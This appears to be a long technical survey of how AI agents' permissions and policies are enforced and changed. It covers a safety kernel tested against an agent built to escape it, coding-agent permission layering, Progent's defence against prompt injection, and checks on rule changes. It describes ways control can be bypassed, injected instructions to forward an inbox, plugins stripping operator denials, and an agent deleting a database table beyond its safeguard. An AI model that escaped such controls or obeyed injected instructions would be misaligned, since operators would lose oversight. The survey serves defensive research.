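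The kernel signs each log entry with its own key, and the chain of entries is also signed with the operator's key, so an attacker who takes over the kernel cannot produce a complete false log. The attacker could still make the kernel approve a forbidden refund and log it as permitted. Dobrin and Chmiel say that anyone with the operator's public key can detect this by recomputing the decision from the policy and the request and comparing it with the one the kernel signed.

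The public key is not enough for this, because it only verifies signatures. The auditor also needs the request, any facts the decision depended on, the version of the decision code, and the rule set *v*(*i*) that applied to the action. A signed release record identifies the code, but Dobrin and Chmiel describe no log field for the rule version and no archive of past rule sets.

If an auditor checks the $350 refund next month against the current $200 limit, a valid approval looks like evidence of a break-in. If the auditor assumes the $500 limit instead, a $350 refund that a compromised kernel approved at 15:00 looks correct. Recording every rule change in the same log would solve this, because each action's position in the log would show which rules applied.

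The log also records only permitted actions. If the owner raised the limit and the kernel kept refusing $300 refunds, the log would not show the mistake.

Someone who holds the operator's key can sign a harmful policy, and the architecture will not stop it. Outsiders can detect the misuse afterwards, and Dobrin and Chmiel have a prototype that would require several people to sign.

### What the proofs cover

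Dobrin and Chmiel prove that the system fails closed, once for a model of the design and once for part of the actual code.

For the model, they used Z3, a program that searches for values that satisfy a logical formula. The theorem covers every state σ of the model:

gate_ok(σ) ∧ fail_closed_config(σ) ⇒ allow(σ) ∧ ¬transport_error(σ).

When the system is configured to fail closed, the gate lets an action through only if the kernel allowed it and no communication error occurred. Z3 proved that no state breaks this rule.

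The theorem depends on the configuration. A second check confirmed that the model also contains a fail-open configuration, and the guarantee no longer holds if someone switches to it.

"The Unfireable Safety Kernel" reports a check of the code with Kani, a tool that can check a Rust function for all its possible inputs. The checked function belongs to the circuit breaker and has three inputs: the breaker's state (closed, open or on trial), whether the pause after a failure has ended, and whether a trial request is already under way. There are 12 combinations of these inputs. Kani confirmed that the function always refuses while the breaker is open and the pause has not ended, and that it never allows a second trial request while one is under way.

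When this function permits a request, the library may send it to the kernel, which still has to decide on the action. So the proof covers whether the library should try to contact a kernel that has been failing. The function receives no rule, refund amount or policy version, and the proof doesn't cover the code that reads the clock and supplies the function's inputs. There are only 12 cases, so an ordinary test can also check them all, and Dobrin and Chmiel include one.

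"The Unfireable Safety Kernel" reports that policy evaluation, the signing and checking of tokens, and the log were tested but not proved. Both proofs would also hold for a kernel with a limit of $50,000.

### The tests

The main test used a replica of ARYA Labs' production system, a self-improving program that proposes and applies changes to its own components. Dobrin and Chmiel replaced its usual improvement process with an agent built to escape the kernel's control. The agent attempted 1,000 changes. The kernel blocked all 704 that targeted protected parts, such as the policy and the kernel itself, and allowed the other 296, which were harmless.

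They then engaged the kill switch, which the operator uses to withdraw all of the system's freedom to modify itself. The kernel refused all 300 further changes, including 91 harmless ones. The switch tightens the constraints, and the results show that the kernel enforces it once it is on, but not how quickly it takes effect or what happens to a change already in progress.

In a separate series of 6,240 authorisation requests, the kernel never granted the attacker anything it should have refused. The compiled Rust kernel handled 6,038 of them, and simpler test versions handled the rest.

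Dobrin and Chmiel note that their tests cover only the kinds of attack they chose, so the results do not rule out other successful attacks. They also note that the tests recorded the kernel's decisions without confirming that each permitted change was made and kept. Outsiders can reproduce the proofs from the published code, but not the main test, which comes from the records of ARYA Labs' system. No external team has yet attacked a live installation.

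The tests also assumed that the attacker could neither read the operator's signing key nor write to the rule store's environment, the two things someone would target to change the rules without permission. The results are therefore evidence that the kernel applies its rules under attack, but they don't show how well the process for changing those rules would withstand an attack. No test changed an ordinary rule while requests were waiting.

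### Replacing the enforcer's own code

The first version of the kernel was in Python. Moving it to Rust changed the enforcer itself, which is harder to control than changing a rule. This is because a new enforcer may apply every existing rule slightly differently, whereas a new refund limit affects only refunds.

Dobrin and Chmiel generated 1,000 test requests and sent each to both versions, using the same signing key and artificial clock. All 1,000 signed outputs matched byte for byte, apart from four excluded fields that naturally differ, such as the time of issue. Both versions also rejected 17 kinds of attack with the same error codes and explanations.

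After the new kernel went live, they began running a full daily comparison against the production system, including the rule store. The first run found nine differences that an earlier check, using only a sample of the tests, had missed. Some concerned the reason given for a refusal, the order of checks or the treatment of malformed requests. Others concerned the decision itself or the treatment of rules registered a second time, which is part of the procedure for changing rules.

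Each difference arose because the new request-handling code had drifted from the old, the expected answer in the test was out of date, or the Rust version had a bug. Dobrin and Chmiel do not report how many differences had each cause, or whether the new kernel permitted anything the old one would have refused.

Agreement with the old version also doesn't prove that the new one is correct. If the Python kernel treated an empty pattern set as permission for everything, a perfect copy would too. Deliberate corrections show up as differences, so someone has to decide whether each difference is an error or an improvement.

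A background program checks for a substituted kernel by comparing the running kernel's hash with a release record signed by the operator. It raises an alert if they differ, but apparently does not stop the kernel. The paper describes no expiry date for the release record and no check that it is the latest. An attacker who could present an old record along with the old kernel might bring back a bug that the operator had fixed. TUF uses version numbers to prevent this kind of rollback.

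### Microsoft's and Galileo's tools

Dobrin and Chmiel compare their kernel with two widely promoted open-source tools, Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit and Agent Control, from the AI company Galileo. They argue that in both tools the agent's own software has to invoke the check, so a call that omits it goes unchecked. The projects' own documents largely support this.

Microsoft (2026) released its toolkit in April. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* describes the toolkit as middleware in the application and recommends containers and network rules to catch attempts to escape. The toolkit can also run as a separate program beside the agent, which Dobrin and Chmiel do not mention. But according to Microsoft's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agent or the software coordinating it must call that program explicitly, because automatic interception is planned but not yet available.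 Running the toolkit separately therefore protects the decision but does not guarantee that the check takes place.

A developer can replace the toolkit's rules without restarting the agent. The toolkit blocks new checks, clears the old rules, loads the new ones and then lets checks resume, so no check should use a mix of old and new rules. By default, the toolkit allows every action when no rules are loaded, although it refuses an action if an error occurs during the check. The FAQ does not explain what happens if the new files are missing or unreadable once the old rules are cleared. An operator can avoid the risk of allowing everything by using the toolkit's strict mode, which denies any action that no rule explicitly allows.

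Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* describes a newer policy layer for the toolkit. This layer returns a refusal whenever an error occurs and keeps no memory between calls. The host, the software that runs the agent, submits the rules with each request and carries out the verdict. The host therefore chooses *v*(*i*) for every action. If it submits last week's rules, the policy layer has no record of a newer version, so the host must prevent rollbacks itself.

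Microsoft's stated aim for audit records is more specific than Dobrin and Chmiel's. On the project's introductory page, *Agent Governance Toolkit*, Microsoft lists which policy was active among the things an auditor must be able to establish. Its draft *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification* provides for a hash-linked log and for reconstructing past decisions.

In Galileo's Agent Control, developers mark each function they want to control. Sheth explains in *Announcing Agent Control* that a marked function requests a decision from a server or from a local copy of the rules. If the action is denied, an error inside the agent's program stops it. As Dobrin and Chmiel say, the decision can be made outside the agent's process, but enforcement remains inside. They also cite Sheth's account of an agent that deleted a company's database table through a tool that the company's safeguard did not cover.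 The company had written that safeguard itself, so the incident illustrates the general weakness, not a failure of Agent Control.

Sheth writes that the next request automatically uses a changed rule, but according to its documentation, Agent Control's Python library refreshes its stored rules only every 60 seconds by default. If a refresh fails, the library keeps the old rules, which the documentation calls "fail-open behavior". An agent that relies on the stored copy could keep paying refunds up to the old $500 limit for as long as a minute after the owner lowers it, and for much longer if the connection fails.

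A proposal in Agent Control's issue tracker shows how new enforcer code can change the effect of rules that nobody has edited. Three of the tool's checking components allowed an action by default when they failed. The proposal would make refusal the default, set separately for each rule. On its own, this change would make every existing rule that relied on the old default start blocking actions as soon as the tool was upgraded. To avoid this, the developers propose recording the old behaviour explicitly for existing rules and applying the new default only to later ones. The old rules would then continue to allow actions when checks fail until someone reviews each one. The developers also want to release the server and the agents' libraries together, because an old library would misread the new server's answers and block actions that should only be logged.

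Dobrin and Chmiel believe their kernel is the only released system that meets all four requirements and has a machine-checked proof of failing closed. Their comparison omits at least one similar product. Mindburn Labs' *HELM AI Kernel* describes open-source software that sits between an agent's tool calls and the systems they affect, fails closed, and signs receipts that anyone can check offline. The description doesn't establish whether an agent could bypass the software or whether it has a comparable proof, but Dobrin and Chmiel's claim needs a wider comparison.

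"The Unfireable Safety Kernel" describes its kernel and Galileo's system as complementary, and suggests that the kernel could enforce policies written in Galileo's system. The check would then be hard to avoid, and policy teams could keep their editing tools. The shop's new refund limit would pass through Galileo's server and a translator before reaching the kernel, and a translation error could loosen the limit even if both systems worked correctly.

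## Coding agents: rule changes from models, plugins and remote approvers

A coding agent writes and runs code on a programmer's computer, where it can read files, run commands and fetch web pages. Suppose the shop's programmer uses one to maintain the refund software. The shop's administrator, the project team and the programmer all write rules for that agent, and a plugin may add more. The programmer also creates rules by answering the agent's requests for permission. The program that runs the agent acts as the enforcement kernel, so it has to combine these rules and decide who may change each one.

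### How allow, ask and deny rules combine

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads its settings from five levels. From highest to lowest, they are:

1. the organisation's managed settings
2. options the programmer gives when starting a session
3. the programmer's own settings for one project
4. the settings a team shares for that project
5. the programmer's settings for all projects.

If two levels set the same single value, such as which model to use, Claude Code uses the value from the higher level. It merges lists, including lists of permission rules, so each level can add rules but cannot remove those of another level.

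According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, an allow rule lets Claude Code run a tool call without approval, an ask rule makes it request approval, and a deny rule blocks the call. If a call matches more than one kind of rule after the rules are merged, deny takes precedence over ask, and ask over allow. Claude Code usually asks about a call that no rule matches, although some read-only commands run without a prompt.

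A denial therefore holds whichever level it comes from. If the programmer denies reading `keys.txt`, which holds the shop's payment keys, an allow rule in the team's settings does not override it. An administrator can turn merging off so that only the organisation's permission rules count. This can tighten the constraints, but it also discards any denials that programmers wrote for themselves.

Other coding agents combine rules differently, according to *When Answering Is Administering* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026). In OpenAI's Codex, the strictest matching rule wins, so a denial again overrides any permission. Google's Gemini CLI ranks each rule by its tier number plus a thousandth of its priority, so a user's rule, which is in tier 4, has rank 4.300 if its priority is 300. The matching rule with the highest rank decides, and a denial wins a tie. An administrator's denial outranks every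 user rule, but within the user tier, a new allow rule with a higher priority can override an existing denial.

### How administrator rules reach the agent

Anthropic's *Server-managed settings* describes two ways to deliver an organisation's rules to Claude Code. An Owner or Primary Owner can edit the rules in a web console, and Claude Code fetches them when it starts and every hour after that. Alternatively, device-management software can install the rules on each computer, where the operating system can prevent the user from editing them.

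Most changes apply to running sessions without a restart. If the administrator forbids the `deploy` command in the console at 14:00, a session that last fetched its rules at 13:59 could still run the command until 14:59.

If the console and the file on each computer both contain settings, Claude Code by default uses the console's and ignores the file's, with some exceptions. If the shop had twenty denials in the file and someone added one unrelated restriction in the console, Claude Code would apply the new restriction but not the twenty denials. An administrator can avoid this by choosing the option that applies every source.

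If Claude Code cannot fetch the console's rules at startup, it uses the copy from the last successful fetch and warns the user. If it has never fetched them on that computer, it starts without them but still applies any rules installed on the device. An administrator can instead make Claude Code exit when the fetch fails. Anthropic can also require an organisation's settings before a session starts, in which case Claude Code must either fetch them or have a recent stored copy.

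These stricter options apply at startup, but the hourly fetch fails open, so a session that loses its connection continues under the rules it already has. The Update Framework uses expiry dates to limit how long outdated information stays in use, but Claude Code's documentation describes no comparable limit for a running session.

The administrator's power over the programmer's computer also has limits. In an interactive session, Claude Code asks the programmer to approve new settings that would run commands or weaken the sandbox that confines the agent's commands, and it exits if the programmer refuses. This gives the programmer some protection if an attacker takes over the administrator's account. A block of credential settings that contains only denials needs no approval, because it only restricts the agent.

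Anthropic describes the console's rules as a control on the user's machine, not a security boundary. On a computer the organisation does not manage, a user can bypass them without administrator rights. The rules can restrain the model but not a programmer determined to avoid them. Anthropic keeps an audit log that shows which account and device changed the console's rules and refers to the old and new values.

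Codex separates requirements, which users cannot override, from managed defaults, which they can change during a session (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Enterprise Admin Setup*). If a user's setting conflicts with a requirement, Codex uses a compatible value and notifies the user (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Enterprise Managed Configuration*).

OpenAI's *Managed configuration* lists three sources of requirements: OpenAI's cloud service, device management on Apple computers, and a file on the machine. For each field, Codex uses the value from the first source in that order that sets it. An empty list counts as a value, so an empty list in the cloud overrides a non-empty one in the file.

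Codex can fetch the cloud requirements when someone signs in with a Business or Enterprise account. In one OpenAI example, these requirements make the agent ask before it starts a command shell. If Codex cannot load the requirements for these accounts, it fails closed and stops loading its configuration. An outage can therefore stop the shop's programmer from working in Codex, whereas Claude Code by default would let her continue under possibly outdated rules.

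### Progent: a model proposes changes during the task

Rules written in advance may not fit a task whose needs become clear only as the agent works. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets a language model write an agent's rules and revise them during the task, while a separate program limits which revisions take effect automatically.

A Progent rule allows or forbids calls to a tool when their arguments meet set conditions. For example, a rule could allow payments of up to $200 to the card on file. Progent checks the forbid rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. When it blocks a call, by default it returns an explanation so that the agent can try another way.

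Progent classifies each policy change as an expansion or a narrowing. It uses the solver Z3 to search for a call that the new policy allows and the old one does not. The change is an expansion if such a call exists and otherwise a narrowing, even if both policies allow the same calls. A change that lowers the refund limit but also permits gift cards is therefore an expansion.

The update procedure works as follows:

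1. Before the agent reads any outside data, the model writes the first policy from the user's request.
2. The agent proposes a call, and Progent allows or blocks it under the current policy.
3. After the call, the model decides whether the policy may need an update. It sees the request and the call but not the result, because the result might contain an attacker's instructions.
4. If an update may be needed, the model reads the result and writes a new policy.
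5. Z3 compares the two policies. Progent applies a narrowing automatically, but an expansion needs approval.
6. The agent proposes its next call, and Progent checks it under whichever policy is now in force.

In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes expanding the policy to allow reading messages and posting on Slack. When the agent finds the account's name, the model narrows the policy to allow posting only to that account. One of the messages contains an attacker's instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If this leads the model to propose permission to send email, Z3 classifies the change as an expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

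The set of allowed calls can only shrink between approved expansions. The procedure updates the policy after one call returns and before the next begins, so *v*(*i*) is the policy in force when the agent proposes call *i*. Progent does not undo the effects of earlier calls, so a payment already in a bank's queue would still go out.

Protection against a bad expansion depends on who or what approves it. Users can set Progent to approve all expansions, refuse them all, follow a separate rule for each tool, or ask a person. Goujon's model always requires two signatures to loosen a rule.

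Shi and colleagues tested several of these settings on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o both as the agent and to write the policies:

| Setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First policy only, without updates | 2.5% |
| Updates, with every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| Updates, with a person reviewing the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

Most of the reduction came from the first policy. Updates cut the remaining attacks further, even when Progent approved every expansion, and helped the agent complete more ordinary tasks. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so a person would have had few to review. But the 0% result assumes a reviewer with strong security awareness, who would never allow payments to just any recipient. A reviewer who approves requests out of habit would be closer to the 1.0% setting.

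On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of harmless tools relevant to the task.

Gong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space*, object to having a model write rules while the agent is working. They had a model generate rules for the same function several times, and even with its randomness set to the minimum, the results had a similarity of only about 0.76, where 1 means identical. They prefer to generate rules during development, when people can review and improve them.

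Z3 does not remove this problem because it compares each new policy with the one before it, so nothing checks the first policy unless a person reviews it. If the model initially allows refunds of up to $5,000, the limit may still be too high even after later policies lower it.

Progent also supports human-written generic policies that stay fixed during a task. Their explicit rules take precedence over the task's policy, so changing the task's policy does not let the model allow a call they forbid or block one they permit. Shi and colleagues claim that the combined policies never allow more than the generic policy alone. Their algorithm does not guarantee this, because when no generic rule matches a call, the task's policy decides and may allow it.

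### Answering a request and changing the rules

In Progent, the approver knows that the request is for a rule change. A coding agent's prompt can be less clear, because one click can both approve a command and change the rules for later requests. When Claude Code asks to run a command, the programmer can choose "Yes, and don't ask again", which Anthropic says saves an allow rule in her settings for the project.

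This is reasonable for the programmer, who is entitled to do both. But she may let another party, such as a security plugin, an approval service or a phone app, answer prompts for her. Anthropic says that an approval from a hook, a small program that can answer prompts, does not override a deny rule. That protects the rules during a single decision, but it doesn't settle whether the answering party may change the rules for the next one.

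Access-control systems have long separated the power to request a decision from the power to change the policy. In Flask, for example, asking the security server for a decision and loading a new policy are different operations. Fei and colleagues studied coding agents that give both powers to the same party, and found that several deployed agents accepted rule changes they should have refused.

Banning all such changes would break the "don't ask again" option for everyone who answers through a phone app or a plugin, so Fei and colleagues worked out exactly which changes an agent can safely accept.

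### The denied set and the safety condition

The operator is the person who runs the agent, and *R*₀ is the operator's original rule set. For any rule set *R*, the denied set *M*(*R*) contains every action that at least one of the agent's checks refuses under *R*. These checks may include one that allows or refuses tool calls and a sandbox that limits which files and websites a command can reach.

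Each accepted change produces a new rule set, so a run goes through *R*₀, *R*₁, *R*₂ and so on. The agent is safe if every rule set *R* that it can reach satisfies

*M*(*R*) ⊇ *M*(*R*₀).

Anything the operator denied at the start must stay denied for every possible *R*₀ and every sequence of answers, including when several parties work together.

Ask rules add nothing to *M*(*R*), because the party answering those requests can approve them itself. They matter again in later sessions, when the operator may answer instead. For changes that outlast the session, Fei and colleagues therefore give a stricter condition, under which no call may move from "deny" to "ask" or from "ask" to "allow".

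The condition covers changes made by answering parties, not by the operator. If the programmer herself removes a denial, her new rules become *R*₀ from then on. The agent can apply the condition correctly only if it knows that she made the change.

### What an agent can accept with and without records of authors

Suppose the agent stores its rules without recording who wrote them. Fei and colleagues prove that it is safe if and only if every change it accepts from *R* to *R′* satisfies

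*M*(*R′*) ⊇ *M*(*R*).

One direction is simple. If no accepted change removes a denial, the denied set never shrinks, so it always contains *M*(*R*₀).

For the other direction, suppose the agent accepts a change that removes a denial from *R*. This might be harmless if the denial came from a plugin, but another operator could have started with exactly the rules in *R*. Given the same rules and the same proposed change, the agent would accept the change there too, and that operator would lose a denial. An agent without records must therefore treat every denial as the operator's.

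Records of authorship allow more. Let *R<sub>c</sub>* be the rules in *R* that author *c* wrote. When party *e* proposes a change, the agent can accept it if

*M*(*R′<sub>c</sub>*) ⊇ *M*(*R<sub>c</sub>*) for every author *c* other than *e*.

Each party can then remove its own restrictions but nobody else's. This requires that one party's denial stands whatever the others allow, as in Claude Code's permission check. It does not hold for a check against a list of permitted websites, because any party that adds a site to the list lifts the restriction on it for everyone. The agent has to refuse such additions or take the list from a source that answering parties cannot change.

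Both results are tight, meaning that no safe agent with the same information could accept more.

### An example with three rules

Suppose the shop's coding agent has these rules:

1. Deny reading `keys.txt` (written by the programmer).
2. Allow running the tests (written by the programmer).
3. Deny running `deploy`, which puts new code into use (added later by a security plugin).

The original rule set *R*₀ contains rules 1 and 2, so *M*(*R*₀) contains only reading `keys.txt`. Adding rule 3 enlarges the denied set, so the agent can accept it. The plugin then asks to delete one of the three rules. The table shows how three kinds of agent should respond:

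| Rule to delete | No record of authors | Compares what each author's rules deny | Checks only who wrote the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| 2 | Accept | Accept | Refuse |
| 3 | Refuse | Accept | Accept |

Deleting rule 1 would let the agent read the payment keys. Rule 2 denies nothing, so deleting it would only make the agent ask before running the tests. Without records of who wrote rule 3, the agent can't rule out that the programmer did, so the plugin can't undo its own restriction.

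The last column is a simpler version of the second. The agent accepts a deletion only from the party that wrote the rule. It refuses some harmless changes, such as deleting rule 2, but it never has to work out what a set of rules denies, which can be difficult. A computer can quickly check whether the remaining rules cover a deleted denial if the rules use only one kind of wildcard (a symbol that stands for other characters), but no known method is fast in every case when they mix several kinds.

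The agent must compare each author's rules separately, because two steps that look harmless can together remove a denial. Suppose the plugin adds its own copy of rule 1 and then requests deletion of the original. If the agent checks only that reading `keys.txt` is still denied, it will allow the deletion, because the copy still denies the read. The plugin can then delete the copy. An agent that compares the programmer's rules before and after each change would refuse to delete the original.

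Records also let the agent delete exactly the rules that the plugin wrote when the programmer uninstalls it. Without records, the agent can't tell a plugin's rule from an identical one the programmer wrote, so a clean-up may remove hers as well. Gemini CLI labels each rule from an extension with the extension's name and deletes those rules when the extension stops.

A saved "always" answer needs its own condition, because it often covers more than the command in question. Fei and colleagues prove that saving answers is safe for every operator's rules in only two cases, when the saved rule covers just the call the agent asked about or when it ranks no higher than any denial. Where denials always win, the second case holds automatically for the permission check.

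### Thirteen designs and a repair

According to Fei and colleagues, whether a design keeps the operator's restrictions depends on three facts: what an answering party may change, how each check combines its rules, and whether the agent records who wrote each rule. Of thirteen designs in ten systems, they used these facts to predict that five would keep every restriction, seven would not, and one would keep them in its permission check but not in its sandbox. The five expected to keep every restriction include Claude Code's managed settings, Gemini CLI's treatment of extensions, the coding agent in Microsoft's VS Code editor, and Progent.

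All thirteen predictions were correct. Fei and colleagues ran nine of the designs and checked the other four against source code or a model of the policy. The strongest evidence is the five predictions they wrote down before running the systems, since it is easy to fit a prediction to behavior you already know. Five other coding agents they examined avoid the problem because only the operator can answer prompts.

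Fei and colleagues' repair adds one check at the point where the agent applies rule changes, regardless of what kind of party answered the permission request. If a change could shrink the set of denied actions, the agent rejects the whole answer, including the approval that came with it. When they added this check to copies of Claude Code, the operator's restrictions held in all 42 runs, and legitimate changes still went through.

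They also simulated 20,000 random runs in which three parties proposed changes and could work together. The filters that met the proven conditions kept all of the operator's restrictions. A filter that protected the permission check but not the sandbox lost at least one restriction in more than a third of the runs. Every filter took at most 1.2 milliseconds per decision.

The simulation also showed why the agent must check its layers separately. A denial that lasts for one session can make a permanent denial look unnecessary, but if the agent deletes the permanent one, nothing denies the action once the session ends. When the filter without author records compared the merged rules instead of each combination of layers a session might load, it lost a restriction in 238 of the 20,000 runs.

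The repair should disrupt few existing tools. Of 2,227 plugins from Claude Code's marketplace, only two send rule changes with their answers, and both would keep working. The tests ran on Linux. The repair covers only changes that arrive with an answer, so it leaves out other files that affect later decisions, such as the settings for plugins and outside tools. Until vendors adopt such a check, Fei and colleagues advise Claude Code's operators to put important denials in the managed settings, which no answer can change.

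They report one response from a project whose software they studied. The developers of opencode, an open-source coding agent, describe its permission system as a convenience for users and not a security boundary, but their development version now saves answers safely.

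## Agenra: comparing the old rules with the new before installing them

Fei and colleagues' check stops a plugin from removing the programmer's restrictions, but people can make mistakes in rules they are entitled to change, and checking a signature won't catch those mistakes. The new rules may permit something nobody meant to permit, or block work that should continue. Blocked work is easy to overlook because even a change that seems only to add permissions can block work.

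Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, give an example in which an agent uses up its permissions. The agent has to delete two objects, A and B, and its list has two entries:

1. one deletion of B
2. one deletion of A.

The monitor counts each call against the first matching entry that has uses left, so the agent can delete A and then B. Suppose an administrator widens entry 1 to cover either object. Deleting A now uses up entry 1, and no remaining entry covers B. The wider list therefore blocks a legitimate task, and it also lets the agent delete A twice, which the old list forbade. Barth and Mitchell noticed the same effect in digital media licences in 2006.

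### Two tests for a change

Agenra is a language for writing agents' permissions, together with a monitor that enforces them. The monitor's core is written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Each tool call must match an entry in each of two lists, the user's permissions and a ceiling set by the application. The monitor counts the call against both lists before the tool runs, and the call still counts if the tool fails.

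Let Adm(*R*) be the set of call sequences that the monitor allows under rule set *R*, starting from a new task. A change from *R* to *R′* preserves existing work if

Adm(*R*) ⊆ Adm(*R′*).

Let *F* be the set of forbidden sequences. The new rules are safe if

Adm(*R′*) ∩ *F* = ∅.

A change can pass either test and fail the other. If the shop raises the limit on refunds per order from one to two, every old sequence still works, but the agent can now pay a customer twice for the same order. Comparing the two rule sets can't show whether the owner wanted that, so someone has to write down what belongs in *F*.

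A change that tightens the rules always fails the first test if the comparison covers every call. For example, lowering the refund limit from $500 to $200 forbids every sequence that contains a $350 refund, as intended. Agenra can restrict the comparison to chosen calls. If the owner chooses refunds of up to $200, the old and new rules treat them alike, and the change can pass.

### How the comparison works

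Agenra compares how many uses each entry has left when the same calls run under both rule sets, so it doesn't have to list every sequence. Let *r<sub>i</sub>* and *r′<sub>i</sub>* be the uses left in entry *i* under the old and new rules, respectively. If the change only raises limits, every entry starts with *r′<sub>i</sub>* ≥ *r<sub>i</sub>*.

Suppose the old rules charge a call to entry *j*. Entry *j* then has uses left under the new rules too, so they charge either *j* or an earlier entry *k*:

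- If both charge *j*, both counts fall by one and the inequality still holds.
- If the new rules charge *k*, the old rules must already have used up that entry, or they would have charged it themselves. So *r<sub>k</sub>* is 0, and *r′<sub>k</sub>* cannot fall below that.

The inequality therefore holds after every call, and the new rules allow every sequence that the old rules allowed. This kind of argument is called a simulation, because each step under the old rules has a matching step under the new ones. In the deletion example, the argument fails after one call, because deleting A leaves an entry for B in the old list but not in the new one.

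Agenra recognises three kinds of change that always preserve existing work: raising limits, adding entries at the end, and swapping neighbouring entries when no call could match both. For other changes with finite limits, a Python program proposes a relation between the old and new counts, and Lean certifies the change only if that relation holds at the start and after every possible step. A mistake in the proposal therefore can't produce a false certificate, but a change that gets no certificate may still be harmless. In timing tests of the three standard kinds of change, the check took about a tenth of a second.

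A better rule for choosing which entry a call counts against would not solve the problem in general. Suppose one entry covers A or B, another covers A or C, and each allows one use. If the agent's first call concerns A, the monitor has to count it against one of them. Using up the first entry blocks a later call on B, and using up the second blocks a later call on C. Because the monitor has to choose before the agent's next call is known, it will sometimes block a call that the other choice would have allowed.

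### Witnesses and replay

When Agenra can't certify a change, it searches possible sequences of tool calls up to a set length. The developer lists the results that each tool might return and defines which outcomes are forbidden and which are useful. A witness is a specific sequence of calls, with arguments and results, that reaches one of these outcomes. Agenra replays the witness by making the same calls on the tools. Matching results confirm the witness. If the results differ, the finding is inconclusive, because the developer's list may have included results that cannot occur together.

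In the main example, an agent has to send the public part of a confidential report to Alice once. With a limit of one send, Agenra searched sequences of up to eight events and found a useful one but no forbidden one. With a limit of two, it found a sequence that sent the report twice, and the replay confirmed it. Agenra separately reports cases where it finds neither a useful nor a forbidden sequence, because a rule set that blocks everything would also look safe.

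The search took 0.8 seconds for sequences of up to six events and 154 seconds for sequences of up to eight, so it is impractical for an agent that takes hundreds of steps.

### What altered rules did

Shivakumar and colleagues made 67 systematic alterations to their rule sets, with these results:

| Result | Altered rule sets |
|---|---|
| Permitted too much | 5 |
| Lost useful work | 22 |
| Did both | 2 |
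| Left the tested verdicts unchanged | 31 |
| Failed at parsing, before any test | 7 |

A reviewer who looked only for excessive permissions would have missed 22 of the 29 harmful changes. Some of the 31 changes that left the verdict the same may also have been harmful, because these tests checked only whether some forbidden sequence and some useful sequence existed. A change could remove one useful sequence and leave another without affecting the verdict.

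A second study tested whether every old sequence survived. It covered 51 changes, including all 24 orderings of a four-entry list, additions, removals, and edits to limits and other conditions. A separately written program explored all the sequences and found that 21 changes preserved existing work and 30 did not. Agenra certified exactly those 21. Sixteen of the certificates came from the three standard kinds of change, and the other five came from proposed relations. Two of the certified changes still broke the separate safety rules. Shivakumar and colleagues wrote the changes themselves, so the results don't show how often Agenra could certify changes that developers make in practice.

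### Why tests of single requests miss lost work

A test of a single request starts with every entry unused, so it can't detect when an earlier call uses up a permission that a later call needs. Shivakumar and colleagues demonstrated this with six required workflows for the deletion example: deleting A alone, B alone, and both objects in either order, as one batch or as separate calls. They forbade deleting A twice, B twice, or a third object, C.

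| Change to the list | Single requests still pass | Required workflows kept | Allows something forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widen the entry for B to cover A or B | Yes | 4 of 6 | Yes |
| Add a second entry for A | Yes | 6 of 6 | Yes |
| Raise the limit for B | Yes | 6 of 6 | Yes |
| Remove the entry for A | No | 1 of 6 | No |
| Reverse the two entries | Yes | 6 of 6 | No |

Testing one complete workflow can also miss the problem. After the first change, the agent can still delete B and then A, so a tester who tries only that order finds nothing wrong. A system that compares single calls, as Progent does, would miss it too. Both lists allow deleting A and deleting B, so the system would find no newly permitted call, classify the change as a narrowing and apply it without approval.

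### A limit that rises from five messages to ten

Shivakumar and colleagues also checked a real change to Dyad, an open-source tool for building apps with AI. Its developers raised the free allowance for its basic agent from five messages to ten per time window. Agenra certified that the change preserves existing work. If each message can go to either of two chats, the old limit allows 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 sequences, including the empty one. All 63 are among the 2,047 sequences that the new limit allows.

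The certificate doesn't show whether ten free messages are too many, and it applies to a simplified version of Dyad. The real program restores a message to the allowance if sending fails, and renews the allowance when the time window ends. Agenra's version does neither, so the result covers only successful messages, sent one at a time in a new window.

### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee covers tasks that start under the new rules, but not tasks that switch to them partway through. To rely on it, the shop would have to let running tasks finish under the old rules, which is acceptable when raising a limit but may be too slow when tightening a rule.

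Agenra also assumes that each call finishes before the next begins, and that tools and human reviewers respond the same way under both rule sets. The Python code that translates the rules and passes calls to the tools has to work correctly, and developers have to declare truthfully what each tool does. In one test, a tool deleted more than its declaration listed, and the monitor allowed it.

The barrier between the agent and the monitor is weaker than the proofs might suggest. It relies on Python objects within one process, and Shivakumar and colleagues acknowledge that this does not isolate arbitrary Python code. An agent that can execute its own code would need to be in a separate process from the monitor to meet Anderson's requirement that the monitor be tamper-proof.

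Comparing two rule sets also can't reveal a rule that both omit. The first policy for the report task required the text sent to Alice to be public, but didn't require it to come from the report. When Shivakumar and colleagues replayed calls from trials with live agents, that policy allowed five messages with text from the wrong source. They added a rule about where the text came from, which blocked all five messages and still allowed the six legitimate orders of steps.

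### Cedar: comparing rules for single requests

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, runs a gateway that checks agents' tool calls. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), customers can describe their rules in ordinary language, and the service converts them to Cedar, an open-source policy language. Software can analyse Cedar rules, which is useful because the translation can go wrong.

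AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes a tool that compares two rule sets and classifies the new one as equivalent, more permissive, less permissive or incomparable. Incomparable means each set allows some requests the other refuses. Like Progent, the tool uses a solver to look for differences, so it covers every possible request rather than a sample.

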